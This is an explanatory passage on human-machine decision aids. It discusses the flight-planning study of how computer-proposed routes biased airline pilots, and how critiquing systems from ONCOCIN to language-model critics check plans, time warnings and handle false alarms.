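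### Planning alongside the machine

The remaining explanation is that a second set of options creates more work. When people and machines both generate options, the person has to think of some, read the machine's, spot duplicates, and compare the rest. If the pilots have two ideas of their own, there is one pair to compare. If the machine adds three different ones, there are five options and ten possible pairs. People rarely compare every pair, but even reading and dismissing the extra options takes time.

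The U.S. Air Force report describes a similar drawback. People combine a system's recommendation with their own understanding of the situation, so the recommendation gives them one more thing to consider, and a decision can take longer with the aid than without it.

This explanation predicts that sharing the work of generating options will be worse than leaving it all to either the person or the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports this result for students' performance with the boxes. None of the other explanations leads naturally to it. If the benefit came from searching the situation or remembering one's own ideas, people who shared the work should have done better than people who left it all to the machine, because they still produced some options themselves. If the problem were that lists interrupt people, a list from the machine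 alone should have interrupted them too.

Extra load therefore fits the experimental results best, but mostly because it fits the number of boxes students dealt with. It fits the awareness results less well. Students who planned alongside the machine understood the situation about as well as students who planned alone, as long as they still made the selection themselves. If reading the machine's options had left them much less time to look at the boxes, their comprehension should have dropped. Perhaps it did, but by too little for the experiment to detect.

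Limited time could still explain both the performance and the comprehension results, but this is tentative. Kaber and Endsley offered their explanations after seeing the results, and the experiment did not track how students divided their time between reading options, inventing them and watching the boxes. A follow-up could give people the same shared task with and without time pressure. If limited time is the cause, the disadvantage of sharing should shrink without time pressure.

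The load explanation also gives no particular reason to keep people generating options. It implies that a machine can help by taking over work completely, including generating options, as long as people use the time they gain to watch the situation. This explanation fits the data best, and it supports not having people and machines plan at the same time, but only weakly supports having people do the planning.

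The balance could be different in slower work. A crew with half an hour to decide can easily read three more options, so load should matter less. But the crew may have to check several displays and talk to a controller to find out what is happening, so the search that planning requires could matter more than it did with every box on one screen. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can predict performance in complex systems from experimental data in this way, and would rather develop design principles from evidence about the complex work itself. Such evidence is probably the only kind that could settle whether the explanation based on search is right, since the students in the box task had nothing to search for.

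## How a machine's wrong suggestion enters the person's decision

Pilots planning a route around a storm have to search for information in a way that the students with the moving boxes did not. For *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a planning tool that spread radar, winds, turbulence and fuel over several displays. They recorded which displays the pilots opened, what they said as they worked and which routes they chose. In one of the four problems, the tool proposed a poor route, so the recordings show how professionals can come to accept a bad proposal.

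### Brittle tools

A brittle system performs well in the cases its designers foresaw and fails outside them. Smith (1997) gives several causes in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. Designers can't foresee every situation. They may knowingly use a simplified model of the task because money, time or technology is limited. They may also misjudge how the system will behave in some situations, or make mistakes when they build it.

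The flight-planning tool was brittle because it treated weather forecasts as fact. It counted any route that avoided the forecast storms as clear, even one that passed right beside a storm. Pilots know that storms drift and grow in ways the forecast misses.

Systems that learn from data can be brittle too. The National Academies committee gives the example of a military system that is trained on one adversary's tactics and would do poorly against another. The committee adds that users may be completely unaware of the flawed assumptions behind a system's results.

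The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision, since a person can apply knowledge the tool lacks. But this works only if people still apply that knowledge after seeing the tool's answer.

### Three versions of one tool

The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten of them to each of three versions of the tool.

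In the sketching-only version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points on a map. The computer then filled in the recommended altitudes, the arrival time and the fuel remaining, but it never proposed a route. This version was a what-if aid, a tool that computes the consequences of a change the person proposes.

The on-request version added a search function. The pilot set the destination and limits on turbulence and precipitation, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits.

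The automatic version had both these functions and, as soon as the problem appeared, also displayed a route based on limits of no turbulence and no precipitation. The experimenters told these pilots they could accept the computer's route, keep the original one or develop their own.

All the pilots worked through the same four problems in the same order. The computer's proposals were sound in the first two, so pilots with the automatic version had seen it do well twice before it did badly. That may have made them trust it more.

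The study compares a what-if aid with two aids that generate options, and none of the three criticised a pilot's plan. The automatic version showed a single route rather than a list, so it in effect selected an option as well as generating it. The study therefore can't show whether generating or selecting influenced the pilots more.

### A poor route through Texas

The third problem involved a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, two minutes after take-off. Thunderstorms were scattered over a large area, and one directly on the flight path reached 43,000 feet, which was 10,000 feet above the aircraft's maximum altitude. The pilots could try to go around the storms to the east or west.

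The eastern route ran between two severe storms that could grow and merge, and passed very close to where an intense storm was forecast to be. The western route was the better choice, although the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight. The automatic version proposed the eastern route. Pilots who used the search function got the eastern route if they asked for no turbulence or precipitation, and the western route if they accepted light amounts of both.

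| | Sketching only | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the computer proposed a route | Never | When the pilot asked | At the start |
| Chose the poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Planned in detail in more than one direction | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Looked at the radar | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Looked at the winds | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

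Nobody flew these routes, so "poor" is the researchers' judgement, but some of the pilots agreed with it. Layton and colleagues describe two who chose the eastern route and said in the debriefing that the western one was better.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, says that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but the counts were only four pilots out of ten and one out of ten. If the design had made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 30 per cent of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples). Layton and colleagues reported no significance test for this result.

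They also wrote that a design had induced 40 per cent of the pilots to choose a poor plan. This overstates the effect, since one pilot in ten chose the same route without a proposal from the computer. The best estimate from these numbers is an increase of 30 percentage points, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

The first problem, where the computer's route was reasonable, provides firmer evidence. A line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland, and all 30 pilots decided to pass north of it. Nine of the ten pilots with the on-request version and nine of the ten with the automatic version took the computer's exact route. Only two of the ten sketching-only pilots chose that route, while six chose one that stayed farther from the storm. Differences this large would arise by chance less than four times in 1,000.

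The computer's proposal strongly influenced which route pilots took, at least when the proposed route was reasonable. A poor proposal probably had some influence too, but the third problem gives only a rough idea of how much.

The influence also seems to depend on the problem. In the fourth problem, a flight past an isolated storm near Dallas, pilots had few plausible routes. Seven pilots with the automatic version took the computer's northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups, but the difference was not significant.

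### What the pilots said as they planned

The pilots' spoken reasoning suggests why the sketching-only group stayed farther from the storm in the first problem. Partway along the northern detour, a pilot had to turn towards the destination or continue past the storm. Pilots who were sketching had to choose the next navigation point, so they enlarged that part of the map. They could then see that an early turn would take them close to the forecast storm, and some began to consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One of them wondered aloud about "how much further north we could go".

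Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country and decided it looked fine. One pilot checked that the route met his limits, saw that it was shorter than the original and left plenty of fuel, and selected it. Nothing he said suggested he had considered the storm's movement.

Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation for this. They proposed that sketching made pilots plan one leg at a time, which led them to look at the enlarged map and then to think about uncertainty. The recordings fit this account, but the experiment did not test it. Researchers could test it by having pilots inspect each leg of a computer-generated route on the enlarged map before accepting it.

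The researchers had predicted that automatic proposals would make pilots think less about uncertainty in the forecast, but they did not realise that this applied to the first problem. They wrote that they had unintentionally behaved like the pilots who used the automatic version.

In the third problem, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version planned in more than one direction, significantly more than in the other groups. This may be partly because they already had an eastern route on the screen and needed to add only a western one. Still, they worked on alternatives rather than simply accepting the computer's suggestion, and four of them chose the poor route anyway.

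One of these pilots compared the computer's eastern route with the original route before looking at any weather. He then studied the weather and sketched a western route, but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence over its last third. He took the computer's route, and said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west.

Several pilots with the automatic version reasoned in much the same way. They rejected the western route because of a single fault, without weighing that fault against those of the eastern route. They had no alternative in mind, so they chose the computer's route. They gave no sign of considering that the storms on either side of it might not follow the forecast.

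These pilots checked the computer's proposal, unlike people who become complacent and stop checking a reliable machine, but they judged their own alternative more harshly. Simply telling people to consider other options might not protect them, since most of these pilots had already done so.

A pilot with the on-request version handled the same problem better. He asked for a route, got the eastern one, and sketched a western alternative. When he found turbulence on one leg of it, he raised the altitude of that leg to avoid it, whereas others gave up on their alternatives. He chose the western route and said he might have to change it as the weather developed.

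Pilots could also make poor plans without a suggestion from the computer. The sketching-only pilot who chose the eastern route built it one leg at a time, picking whichever next point looked farther from the storms, and never compared the complete eastern and western routes. Another sketching-only pilot chose a route all the way around the storms to the east, which used 24 per cent more fuel than the western one. Layton and colleagues concluded that "avoid excessive automation" is too simple a rule, because keeping people involved does not guarantee a good plan.

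### Awareness and bias

Decision bias is the influence of a machine's advice on a person's judgement, which does harm when the advice is wrong. The flight-planning study mainly provides evidence about this bias. Layton and colleagues did not use SAGAT or any other test of situation awareness, so the study's only evidence about awareness is which displays pilots opened and what they said.

The pilots' use of the displays gives little support to the idea that people search less when a machine proposes an option. In the first problem, all ten sketching-only pilots looked at the map of jet routes (the airways that connect navigation points), compared with five of the ten pilots with the automatic version. That was the only clear difference in which displays the groups opened. In the third problem, pilots with the on-request version seemed to look at the least information, but the difference was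 not statistically significant.

These counts could easily miss a difference in awareness, because they record only whether a pilot opened a display, not how closely he studied it. In the first problem, the important difference seems to have been whether the pilot enlarged the map at the right place.

The pilots' comments are more suggestive. Pilots who sketched their own routes showed more evidence of considering where a storm might go if the forecast was wrong, which is a form of projection, or level 3 awareness. This fits the idea that people learn more about a situation when they have to invent a plan. But pilots can think about something without saying it, so their comments don't measure what they would have known if asked.

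Some of the poor choices look more like bias than lost awareness. The pilot who took the computer's eastern route but afterwards preferred the western one may have understood the situation well enough at the time to choose correctly. But he may have seen the problem only once he had time to reflect, and the debriefing doesn't show which explanation is right.

Other mistakes were failures of awareness unrelated to the computer's proposal. The sketching-only pilot who chose the eastern route was looking at the forecast for an hour ahead while planning a leg he would fly almost immediately. The current weather map showed no storms on the western leg he had ruled out. He appeared not to know which map he was looking at, a failure at level 1.

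The study also provides little evidence about the out-of-the-loop problem. Each pilot made a plan and moved on to the next problem, without having to notice that conditions had changed or take over from a failed machine.

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) reports the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. Smith (1997) analyzed both the dispatchers and the pilots, and concluded that a computer's suggestion early in a person's evaluation of a problem can influence how they assess the situation as well as how they compare solutions. The harm may therefore begin before people start choosing, but only a test of their awareness of the situation would show whether they end up knowing less about it.

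### Wrong advice from other kinds of aid

An aid can bias people even when it doesn't propose a course of action. The National Academies committee describes a 2005 study by Metzger and Parasuraman in which air traffic controllers performed better on their own than with an imperfect system for detecting conflicts between aircraft. Conflict detectors identify a problem but don't suggest how to solve it.

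Highlighting can have a similar effect. The committee cites experiments by Yeh, Wickens and colleagues in which a display cued important information in a visual scene. People were more likely to choose a cued target, even if it was the wrong one, and to miss uncued targets. In an earlier study by Kibbe and McDowell, image analysts rarely did better with recommendations from an automatic target recogniser than they or the machine did alone.

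A wrong alert can mislead people just as a wrong route can, which weakens the case for treating decision bias as a special problem of option generation. Critiquing systems are not automatically safe either, because a critique is also advice. A pilot might abandon a sound plan because of a false alarm.

### Showing limits instead of an answer

The committee describes a 2021 study by Friesen and colleagues that compared displays for planning a safe helicopter route. When the aid generated a specific path, pilots tended to follow it even if other paths would have saved fuel and time. They were more likely to choose the best route when the display showed constraints, with several possible paths.

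For the airliner in the holding pattern, a single suggestion would be "Divert to A now." A constraint display might instead show that B stays within reach for another 30 minutes and A for another 60, and it could mark the area the storm is likely to cover. The crew would then use this information to choose a plan themselves.

Friesen's finding is about suggestions that were workable but not the best available, so it is not direct evidence about dangerous advice. It also compares whole displays, so the pilots may have done better because they saw the constraints, because they saw more than one path, or both.

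Layton and colleagues had suggested something similar in 1994. They proposed a map on which pilots set a limit, such as light turbulence, and the computer dimmed every jet route that exceeded it. They thought this would keep pilots involved, because choosing among the remaining routes would require looking at the data.

Such a map could still have the same faults as the tool it is built on. On the flight to San Antonio, a pilot who set the limits to no turbulence and no precipitation would have seen the western route dimmed and the dangerous eastern route still lit. The search function had passed over the western route under those same limits. A constraint display makes the alternatives easier to see, but it doesn't correct a forecast that the computer treats as fact.

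Layton and colleagues also suggested showing the best route in each direction, for example one north of a storm and one south. This might prompt pilots to compare whole routes and ask which would be better if the forecast was wrong. They warned that people might still fixate on the computer's suggestions and miss a better route, or fail to notice that one of the suggestions was poor. They also proposed an alert for routes that pass too close to a developing problem, which would act as a simple critic.

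A designer could instead keep the recommendation and add a statement of how confident the machine is. The committee cites a 1994 experiment by Endsley and Kiris that tried several formats for this, including percentages, bars, rankings and categories such as "high" and "low". The advice did not significantly improve performance, even among novices, and most of the formats slowed people down. With categories, people decided slightly faster than when the system gave no information.

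*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, 2024), a more recent paper on AI in the cockpit, raises the same concern about recommendations. It cites research suggesting that many AI systems are designed around a complete recommendation and ignore the rest of the person's decision-making. On this view, that design is a core reason people rely on such systems inappropriately. The pilots with the automatic version fit this description well, because the computer gave them a finished route before they had assessed the weather.

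### What "30–60%" measures

The National Academies committee writes that people are "much more likely (30–60%)" to make errors when an AI system is wrong than when they get no advice. It cites the flight-planning study, a 1999 study by Olson and Sarter, and a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder on in-flight icing.

In the flight-planning study, the share of pilots choosing the poor route rose from 10 per cent to 40 per cent, an increase of 300 per cent. This doesn't fit the most natural reading of the 30 to 60 per cent figure, which is that wrong advice raises the risk of error by that proportion of its original value. On that reading, an error rate of 10 per cent without advice would rise to only 13 to 16 per cent with wrong advice.

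The range makes more sense in percentage points. Its lower end may come from the 30-point difference between 10 and 40 per cent. The range could also be the share of people who make an error when the advice is wrong, since 30 per cent of pilots with the on-request version and 40 per cent of those with the automatic version chose the poor route. The committee does not say which measure it used, and the flight-planning results do not explain the upper end of 60.

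The difference between these readings matters a great deal to a designer. If the unaided error rate is 10 per cent, a relative increase of 60 per cent raises it to 16 per cent, while an increase of 60 percentage points raises it to 70 per cent. The flight-planning study favours a large effect, but results from a single problem with ten pilots per group can't establish a general rate.

The range also applies only when the advice is wrong. Judging how much harm an aid does overall requires knowing how often it is wrong and how much it helps when it is right. Layton and colleagues deliberately chose a problem on which their tool would fail, so their results don't show how often it would fail in normal use.

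### The cost of losing an independent check

How many of an aid's mistakes a person catches depends on how independently they judge each case. This matters because people often justify an imperfect aid by saying that a person will catch its mistakes. Suppose an aid gives wrong advice in 10 per cent of decisions, and someone judging independently misses 10 per cent of those errors. Then 1 per cent of all decisions go wrong. If seeing the advice raises the miss rate to 50 per cent, 5 per cent go wrong. The table shows the same invented numbers for 1,000 decisions.

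| | Independent check | Check swayed by the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the person catches | 90 | 50 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 50 |
| Share of all decisions | 1% | 5% |

The aid's accuracy and the person's underlying skill are the same in both columns. The columns differ only in how much the advice affects the person's judgement.

This can decide whether the aid is worth having. If the same person would make errors in 3 per cent of decisions without any aid, then the aid with an independent check cuts errors by two-thirds, while the aid with a swayed check makes them more common. The break-even point is a miss rate of 30 per cent. (This assumes that the person never rejects good advice. If they sometimes did, the aid would look worse in both columns.)

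Making an aid more accurate helps less if people also trust it more. Suppose an aid errs 10 per cent of the time and users miss half of its errors, so 5 per cent of decisions go wrong. Designers then halve the error rate to 5 per cent, but users check less carefully and miss 80 per cent of the errors, so 4 per cent of decisions still go wrong. This example illustrates the automation conundrum.

The National Academies committee describes the loss of independence as a change from working in parallel to working in series. Two people who judge a case separately work in parallel, so an error gets through only if both make it. People who see a machine's recommendation first work in series. They tend to anchor on it and then look for information that agrees or disagrees with it, so the machine's error becomes an input to their judgement. The pilot who compared the computer's route with the original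 before he looked at the weather was working in series.

A person can also make the same mistake as the machine without being influenced by it, because some situations are difficult for both. One sketching-only pilot chose the poor eastern route without seeing the computer's proposal. If the weather that causes a tool to make errors also tends to cause pilots to make them, even an independent check will miss more of the tool's errors than the pilots' usual error rate would suggest.

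The flight-planning results roughly indicate how realistic the invented miss rates are. One in ten pilots chose the poor route without a proposal, and four in ten chose it with an automatic one. If the tool gave equally poor advice on one flight in ten, these rates would lead to bad plans on 1 per cent and 4 per cent of flights, respectively. Both figures are very uncertain because so few pilots took part.

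One way to protect independence is to have people commit to a plan before they see the machine's. The flight-planning study, which the committee cites as evidence that the order matters, didn't test this directly. Pilots with the on-request version could ask for a route at any time, and one of those who asked on the San Antonio flight had looked only briefly at the weather. Trials that fix whether the person or the machine goes first, including some trials of critiquing systems, test this better.

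## How a critiquing system works, step by step

A critiquing system needs a plan to work on, so the person has to think before the system contributes. The flight-planning tool in the previous section instead showed the pilots a route through Texas before they had looked at the weather. But making a plan first doesn't guarantee that the person's judgement will be independent. That depends largely on how the system checks the plan, when it displays a warning and what the warning contains.

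Suppose the crew of the circling airliner plans to hold for 45 minutes and then, if the storm hasn't cleared, to fly to B, where their airline has staff. B is 70 minutes away, or 1.167 hours. They would land with

5,200 − 2,400 × (0.75 + 1.167) = 600 kg

of fuel, which is half the required reserve. A critic has to get from the crew's entry to a warning they can use.

### The first critics

Critiquing began in medicine, after doctors objected to programs that told them what to do. ONCOCIN was an expert system for planning cancer treatment, developed at Stanford. *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, by Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues, describes its two main parts, a set of rules called the Reasoner and an interface for physicians called the Interviewer. The program originally produced a list of drugs and doses, and doctors who disagreed had to override it. They found this annoying,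 according to *Design Critiquing Systems*, Robbins's 1998 survey of thirteen systems. The developers therefore had doctors enter their own plans first, and the program commented on significant differences from its own.

At about the same time, Perry Miller built ATTENDING at Yale. An anaesthetist described a patient and a proposed anaesthetic, and the program returned two or three paragraphs of criticism and praise. It contained too little medical knowledge to be effective in practice, so it was used mainly for training. Gerhard Fischer and colleagues later applied the idea to kitchen design in JANUS, which checked the layout while the designer was still arranging cabinets and appliances.

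The developers of the medical critics mainly wanted programs that doctors would accept. They were not trying to protect situation awareness, so their choice of critiquing is not evidence that critiquing protects it.

### Getting the plan and the reason for it

A critic can prevent a mistake only if it receives the plan before the person carries it out. In *Critiquing*, a dissertation on the TraumaTIQ system for emergency doctors, Gertner (1996) found that equipment orders could provide this early information in trauma care. Many procedures need equipment ordered in advance, and a nurse already writes the orders down. If the nurse enters them on an electronic form, the program can check them while the doctor still has time to cancel.

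Getting the information any other way can be a burden. TraumaTIQ extends an existing program. Doctors using an earlier version of that program had to leave the patient's bedside to type, which discouraged them from keeping it up to date. In an airliner, the critic would naturally get its information from the flight computer, where the crew enters the hold and the alternate. It couldn't check a plan to go to B that the pilots had only talked about.

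A critic can also work with incomplete information, up to a point. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, describes a simulation in which human reviewers commented on general practitioners' decisions using only the medical records. The reviewers asked for more information 90 times over 87 visits, and the doctors supplied it for 64 per cent of the requests. The reviewers then left 74 per cent of their comments unchanged, changed the rest and added 15 new ones. Asking for more information would have improved some critiques but interrupted the doctors more. Software may be worse than experienced people at filling gaps in a record.

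The critic then needs information about the plan's purpose. ONCOCIN's developers avoided the problem by supporting a single goal. In JANUS, designers filled in a form with questions such as how large the family was and whether the cook was left-handed, and the program switched off rules that didn't apply. TraumaTIQ infers the doctor's goals from the orders, which is harder because one order can serve several goals. A chest X-ray, for example, can help rule out both blood in the chest cavity and a torn diaphragm. The program selects the goals that the orders support best.

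In the holding case, the crew's goal is to land at the original destination if the storm clears, with B as the fallback. A critic that took B as the goal would treat any fuel burned in the hold as wasted. It would raise a false alarm even if the crew planned to hold for ten minutes.

### Two ways of checking

Hagglund (1993) distinguishes two approaches to critiquing in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*. A differential critic works out its own solution and compares the person's plan with it. An analytic critic evaluates aspects of the plan itself, without needing a complete solution of its own. ONCOCIN was differential, since it compared the doctor's doses with its own. JANUS was analytic, since its rules identified undesirable arrangements of kitchen units without first working out where the stove should go.

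An analytic critic can also simulate the plan by calculating what would happen if the person carried it out. The fuel calculation above is a simple example. A what-if aid can do the same calculation when a pilot asks for it, but the critic does it automatically and compares the result with the reserve.

The table shows how each kind of critic would handle three plans. The differential critic's own solution is to hold for 20 minutes and then fly to A, and it flags any plan that differs. The analytic critic has one rule, that the aircraft must land with at least 1,200 kg of fuel. Neither has information about how the storm may move.

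| Crew's plan | Fuel on landing | Differential critic | Analytic critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 45 minutes, then B | 600 kg | Warning: hold and alternate differ | Warning: fuel below reserve |
| Hold 25 minutes, then B | 1,400 kg | Warning: hold and alternate differ | No warning |
| Hold 20 minutes, then A, as the storm moves towards A | 2,800 kg | No warning | No warning |

The crew has a reason to prefer B, so the second plan may be good, but the differential critic flags it anyway. Robbins notes that such comparisons can be confusing when a problem has several good solutions that look very different. They can also be frustrating, because the critic may only be able to show that its own answer works, not what is wrong with the person's. A designer could have the critic ignore harmless differences, but deciding which ones are harmless requires something like the reserve rule, which makes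 the critic partly analytic.

A differential critic also depends on its own answer being right, as an option-generating aid does. ONCOCIN didn't explicitly advise doctors how to improve their plans, but the obvious way to remove a difference was to move towards the program's answer. If that answer was wrong, the critique could lead a doctor away from a sound plan. A doctor who had made the same mistake as the program would receive no warning.

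An analytic critic misses faults that nobody has written a rule for, so neither critic in the table displays anything about the storm moving towards A. An analytic critic can also be wrong because its simulation is too simple. If the crew holds for 25 minutes and then needs a ten-minute detour on the way to B, the detour will use 400 kg of fuel and they'll land with 1,000 kg, although the critic found no fault in the plan.

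Rules can produce false alarms too, especially when they depend on facts the critic doesn't have. KRI/AG, a program that critiques computer interfaces, recommended keyboard shortcuts for the most frequently used menu items. But it examined only the design of the menus, so it couldn't determine which items people used most.

A critiquing system can also miss faults if it checks each part of a plan separately. The crew could hold for 45 minutes and still reach A with 1,800 kg, or hold for 30 minutes and reach B with exactly 1,200 kg. The long hold and the distant alternate are a fault only in combination. Miller found that anaesthetic plans were relatively easy to critique because their parts were largely independent. The method of intubation, for instance, did not affect the choice of drug. Trauma care is more like the holding example, because the best treatment for one wound can depend on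 how the doctor is treating another.

Hagglund argues that a critic is usually harder to build than an ordinary expert system for the same application, because it has to deal with many possible approaches, not just produce one. This seems right for a critic that must comment sensibly on anything the user might enter. But a critic can also be useful even if its knowledge is very incomplete. Irandoust reports that HYDRA, a later version of JANUS, had only 24 critique rules in one study. In *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems*, Silverman and Wenig (1993) describe a much larger critic, which used 1,500 rules to check the papers in which U.S. Army staff set out what new equipment had to do.

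The better approach depends on how much experts agree about good solutions. A kitchen designer's decisions are mostly matters of preference, so it makes sense to check only a few constraints. Gertner argues that trauma care has enough accepted guidance for a program to compare the doctor's plan with the best one it can produce. A panel of three surgeons had preferred the program's plans to the care patients received, which gave her some reason to use its plans as a standard.

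Designers can also combine the two approaches. HT-ATTENDING, a system for high blood pressure related to ATTENDING, compared the doctor's proposal with a standard sequence of treatments and separately checked for drugs unsuitable for the patient. For the airliner, the analytic approach looks better, at least for fuel, because the reserve is a clear requirement and the crew may have good reasons for choosing a plan that the machine would not select.

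### Ranking the faults and timing the warning

A thorough check can produce more comments than a user wants to read. In the holding case, the critic might find that the plan cuts into the fuel reserve, that another altitude would burn slightly less fuel, and that the airline's crews usually choose A. The reserve matters far more than the other two points, and displaying all three could make it easy to miss.

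Doctors who tried the program behind TraumaTIQ found it hard to see which parts of its advice deserved attention, because it displayed its entire plan for the patient, much of which matched what they already intended to do. Gertner therefore wanted the critic to leave out what the doctor already knew, what any doctor would know, and trivial differences between the doctor's plan and the program's. TraumaTIQ estimates the harm each difference would do, called its expected disutility, and classes the difference as tolerable, non-critical or critical. It then sorts its comments by urgency and can merge related ones.

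Silverman and Wenig describe a similar filter, which decides whether a difference is worth bothering the user about and looks for the explanation that disrupts the user's solution least. The filter's threshold is one of the designer's most important choices, because users receive a stream of minor objections if it is too low and aren't shown serious faults the critic has found if it is too high.

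Timing involves a similar compromise. A passive critic runs only when the user asks for it, so it interrupts less, but the user may ask too late. Irandoust cites a study in which designers often called on a passive critic only after they had built so much on a poor decision that repairing it took a lot of work. An active critic runs by itself and can catch the decision earlier, but professional designers found that it could break their concentration at the wrong moment.

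Fischer and colleagues suggested warning people when they have made a doubtful choice that later choices are likely to depend on. AIDA, a critic for laboratory technicians who identify antibodies in blood, timed its checks to natural breaks in the task. It checked for certain mistakes after every entry, for missing steps when the technician moved to another screen, and for everything else when the technician declared the case finished.

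Flying has fewer breaks of this kind. As Silverman pointed out, nobody in a cockpit or control room announces when one problem ends and the next begins, so the critic has to infer it. But the holding crew's decision does have a deadline, because after 30 minutes they can no longer reach B with the reserve intact. If the pilots are talking to a controller when they enter their plan, the critic can wait a minute or two for them to finish, but a warning after half an hour would come too late to keep B as an option.

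Some critiquing systems step in before the person has made a mistake. SEDAR, a critic for roof design, marked forbidden areas on the drawing as soon as a designer began to place a piece of equipment. Silverman and Wenig report that hints given before or during a task led to better results than corrections after it, in experiments on probability problems and on guessing a rule about numbers. A hint that arrives before someone has a plan can't be a critique of that plan, although Silverman and Wenig call these hints a form of criticism. Their results are therefore better evidence for early help than for critiquing, and early help may have some of the same drawbacks as an early suggestion.

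### A fault or a new plan

The simplest warning for the holding crew would state the fault:

> Landing fuel at B after a 45-minute hold: 600 kg. Required: 1,200 kg.

Alternatively, the critic could supply a new plan:

> Insufficient fuel for B. Hold for 45 minutes, then divert to A. Landing fuel: 1,800 kg.

The system shows the pilots only the fault in their plan, so they have to decide what to change. They could shorten the hold, switch to A or leave for B immediately. To choose, they need the same facts as any crew making its own plan, such as how long they can still reach B.

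If the critic's message includes a plan, the pilots can accept it without finding out any of this. For this part of the decision, the critic is then acting as an option generator, because it has proposed a plan before the pilots have thought about how to repair their own plan.

Recommending a new plan also requires more knowledge than warning about the crew's plan. Fuel arithmetic is enough to show that the crew's plan is faulty, but not that A is a good place to go. If the storm is moving towards A, the recommendation is bad even though the warning is correct. The pilots may be especially likely to accept the recommendation because the system has just caught a real mistake of theirs.

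This is still better than displaying the diversion to A at the start, because the crew has already considered the situation and has a reason for preferring B that they can compare with the suggestion. But they've also just learned that their plan doesn't work, which may make them more willing to accept the system's.

A third version would be "Leave within 30 minutes to land at B with the reserve." Like the constraint displays in the previous section, this gives the crew a limit, in this case on time. It strongly suggests a shorter hold but doesn't recommend a destination.

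Many designers of critics prefer to include the repair. Framer, a critic for designers of computer interfaces, displayed "Add a menu bar" instead of "Menu bar is missing", and the user could press a button to have it added. Robbins thought a critic's purpose was to help people improve their designs, so he gave systems extra credit for offering repairs. Including the repair is sensible when a fault has one obvious remedy, as with the missing menu bar, because the user would learn little from working it out. It makes less sense for a fuel shortage with three possible remedies, because choosing among them is the part of the task that requires awareness.

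The medical critiquing systems often combined objections with proposals. In one example, a doctor wanted to add guanethidine to the treatment of a 59-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a history of heart failure. HT-ATTENDING's critique explained that the drug was difficult to use and should be kept for patients who hadn't responded to others. It then listed three drugs to try first, and gave a lower starting dose in case the doctor used guanethidine anyway. Although the doctor had made the first plan before seeing the critique, the next plan could easily have come from the system.

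Every warning needs to give a reason. Designers who worked with a critiquing system for voice-mail menus began to anticipate and avoid what it would flag. This helps if they understand the rule, but Robbins warns that they could become superstitious about choices that were fine. A crew that saw only "Fuel warning: B" might rule out B, even though they could hold for half an hour and still reach it.

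It also helps if users can respond to the system's criticisms. In Argo, a family of software-design tools that Robbins helped build, users could dismiss a criticism and record why, and it would not appear again. They could also silence a critic for a few minutes. A pilot would need similar controls for minor warnings, but probably not for a warning about the fuel reserve.

### When the critic is a language model

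Early critics such as JANUS were limited because their designers had to think of each fault and write a rule for it. A language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, removes some of this work. It can read a plan in ordinary words, including the pilots' reason for preferring B, and raise points that nobody wrote a rule for, such as whether the staff at B will still be on duty when the aircraft arrives.

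Whether such a critic is differential or analytic depends largely on its instructions. Designers could have the model make its own plan and compare the crew's with it, though its objections may then be differences from its own plan rather than faults in the crew's. Or they could have it test the crew's plan against a list of requirements. If the instruction were only "criticise this plan", it would be hard to know which method the model was using.

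It is also harder to know what a language model will miss. An engineer can read 24 rules about kitchens and see that none concerns lighting. A language model has no such list, so designers have to test it on many plans whose faults they already know. Its critique may change if the pilot words the same plan differently, and the reason it gives for a warning may not be what produced the warning.

False alarms are a particular concern with a model told to find faults, because it can produce a plausible objection to almost any plan, whereas the reserve rule produces no warning at 1,200 kg or above. The model's designers need to make "no fault found" an acceptable answer and measure how often the model gives it when the plan is sound. They also need to resist adding a repaired plan to every warning, which is tempting because the model can easily write one.

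In the holding case, it would make sense for ordinary program code to calculate the fuel and for the language model to interpret the crew's entry and word the result. Current models can do this calculation, but the code will give the same answer every time for the same inputs, and engineers can verify it in advance.

### Rare faults and frequent warnings

Even an accurate critic will produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare enough. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 plans are faulty, and that a critic catches 90 per cent of the faulty plans and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound ones. (These figures are invented.)

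- Of the 50 faulty plans, it flags 45 and misses 5.
- Of the 950 sound plans, it flags 95 and passes 855.

The crew sees 140 warnings, of which 45, or 32 per cent, are right. The critic correctly classifies 90 per cent of both sound and faulty plans, but there are 19 times as many sound plans, so even a small error rate among them produces many false warnings.

The next table changes one number at a time.

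| Critic | True warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are right | Faulty plans missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 45 | 95 | 32% | 5 |
| Catches every fault | 50 | 95 | 34% | 0 |
| Flags 5% of sound plans | 45 | 47.5 | 49% | 5 |
| Flags 1% of sound plans | 45 | 9.5 | 83% | 5 |
| Only 5 plans in 1,000 are faulty | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4% | 0.5 |

Flagging fewer sound plans greatly raises the share of warnings that are right, while catching more faults barely raises it. The last row is the most worrying for aviation because skilled professional crews probably make few seriously faulty fuel plans, and the rarer faulty plans are, the larger the share of the critic's warnings that will be false.

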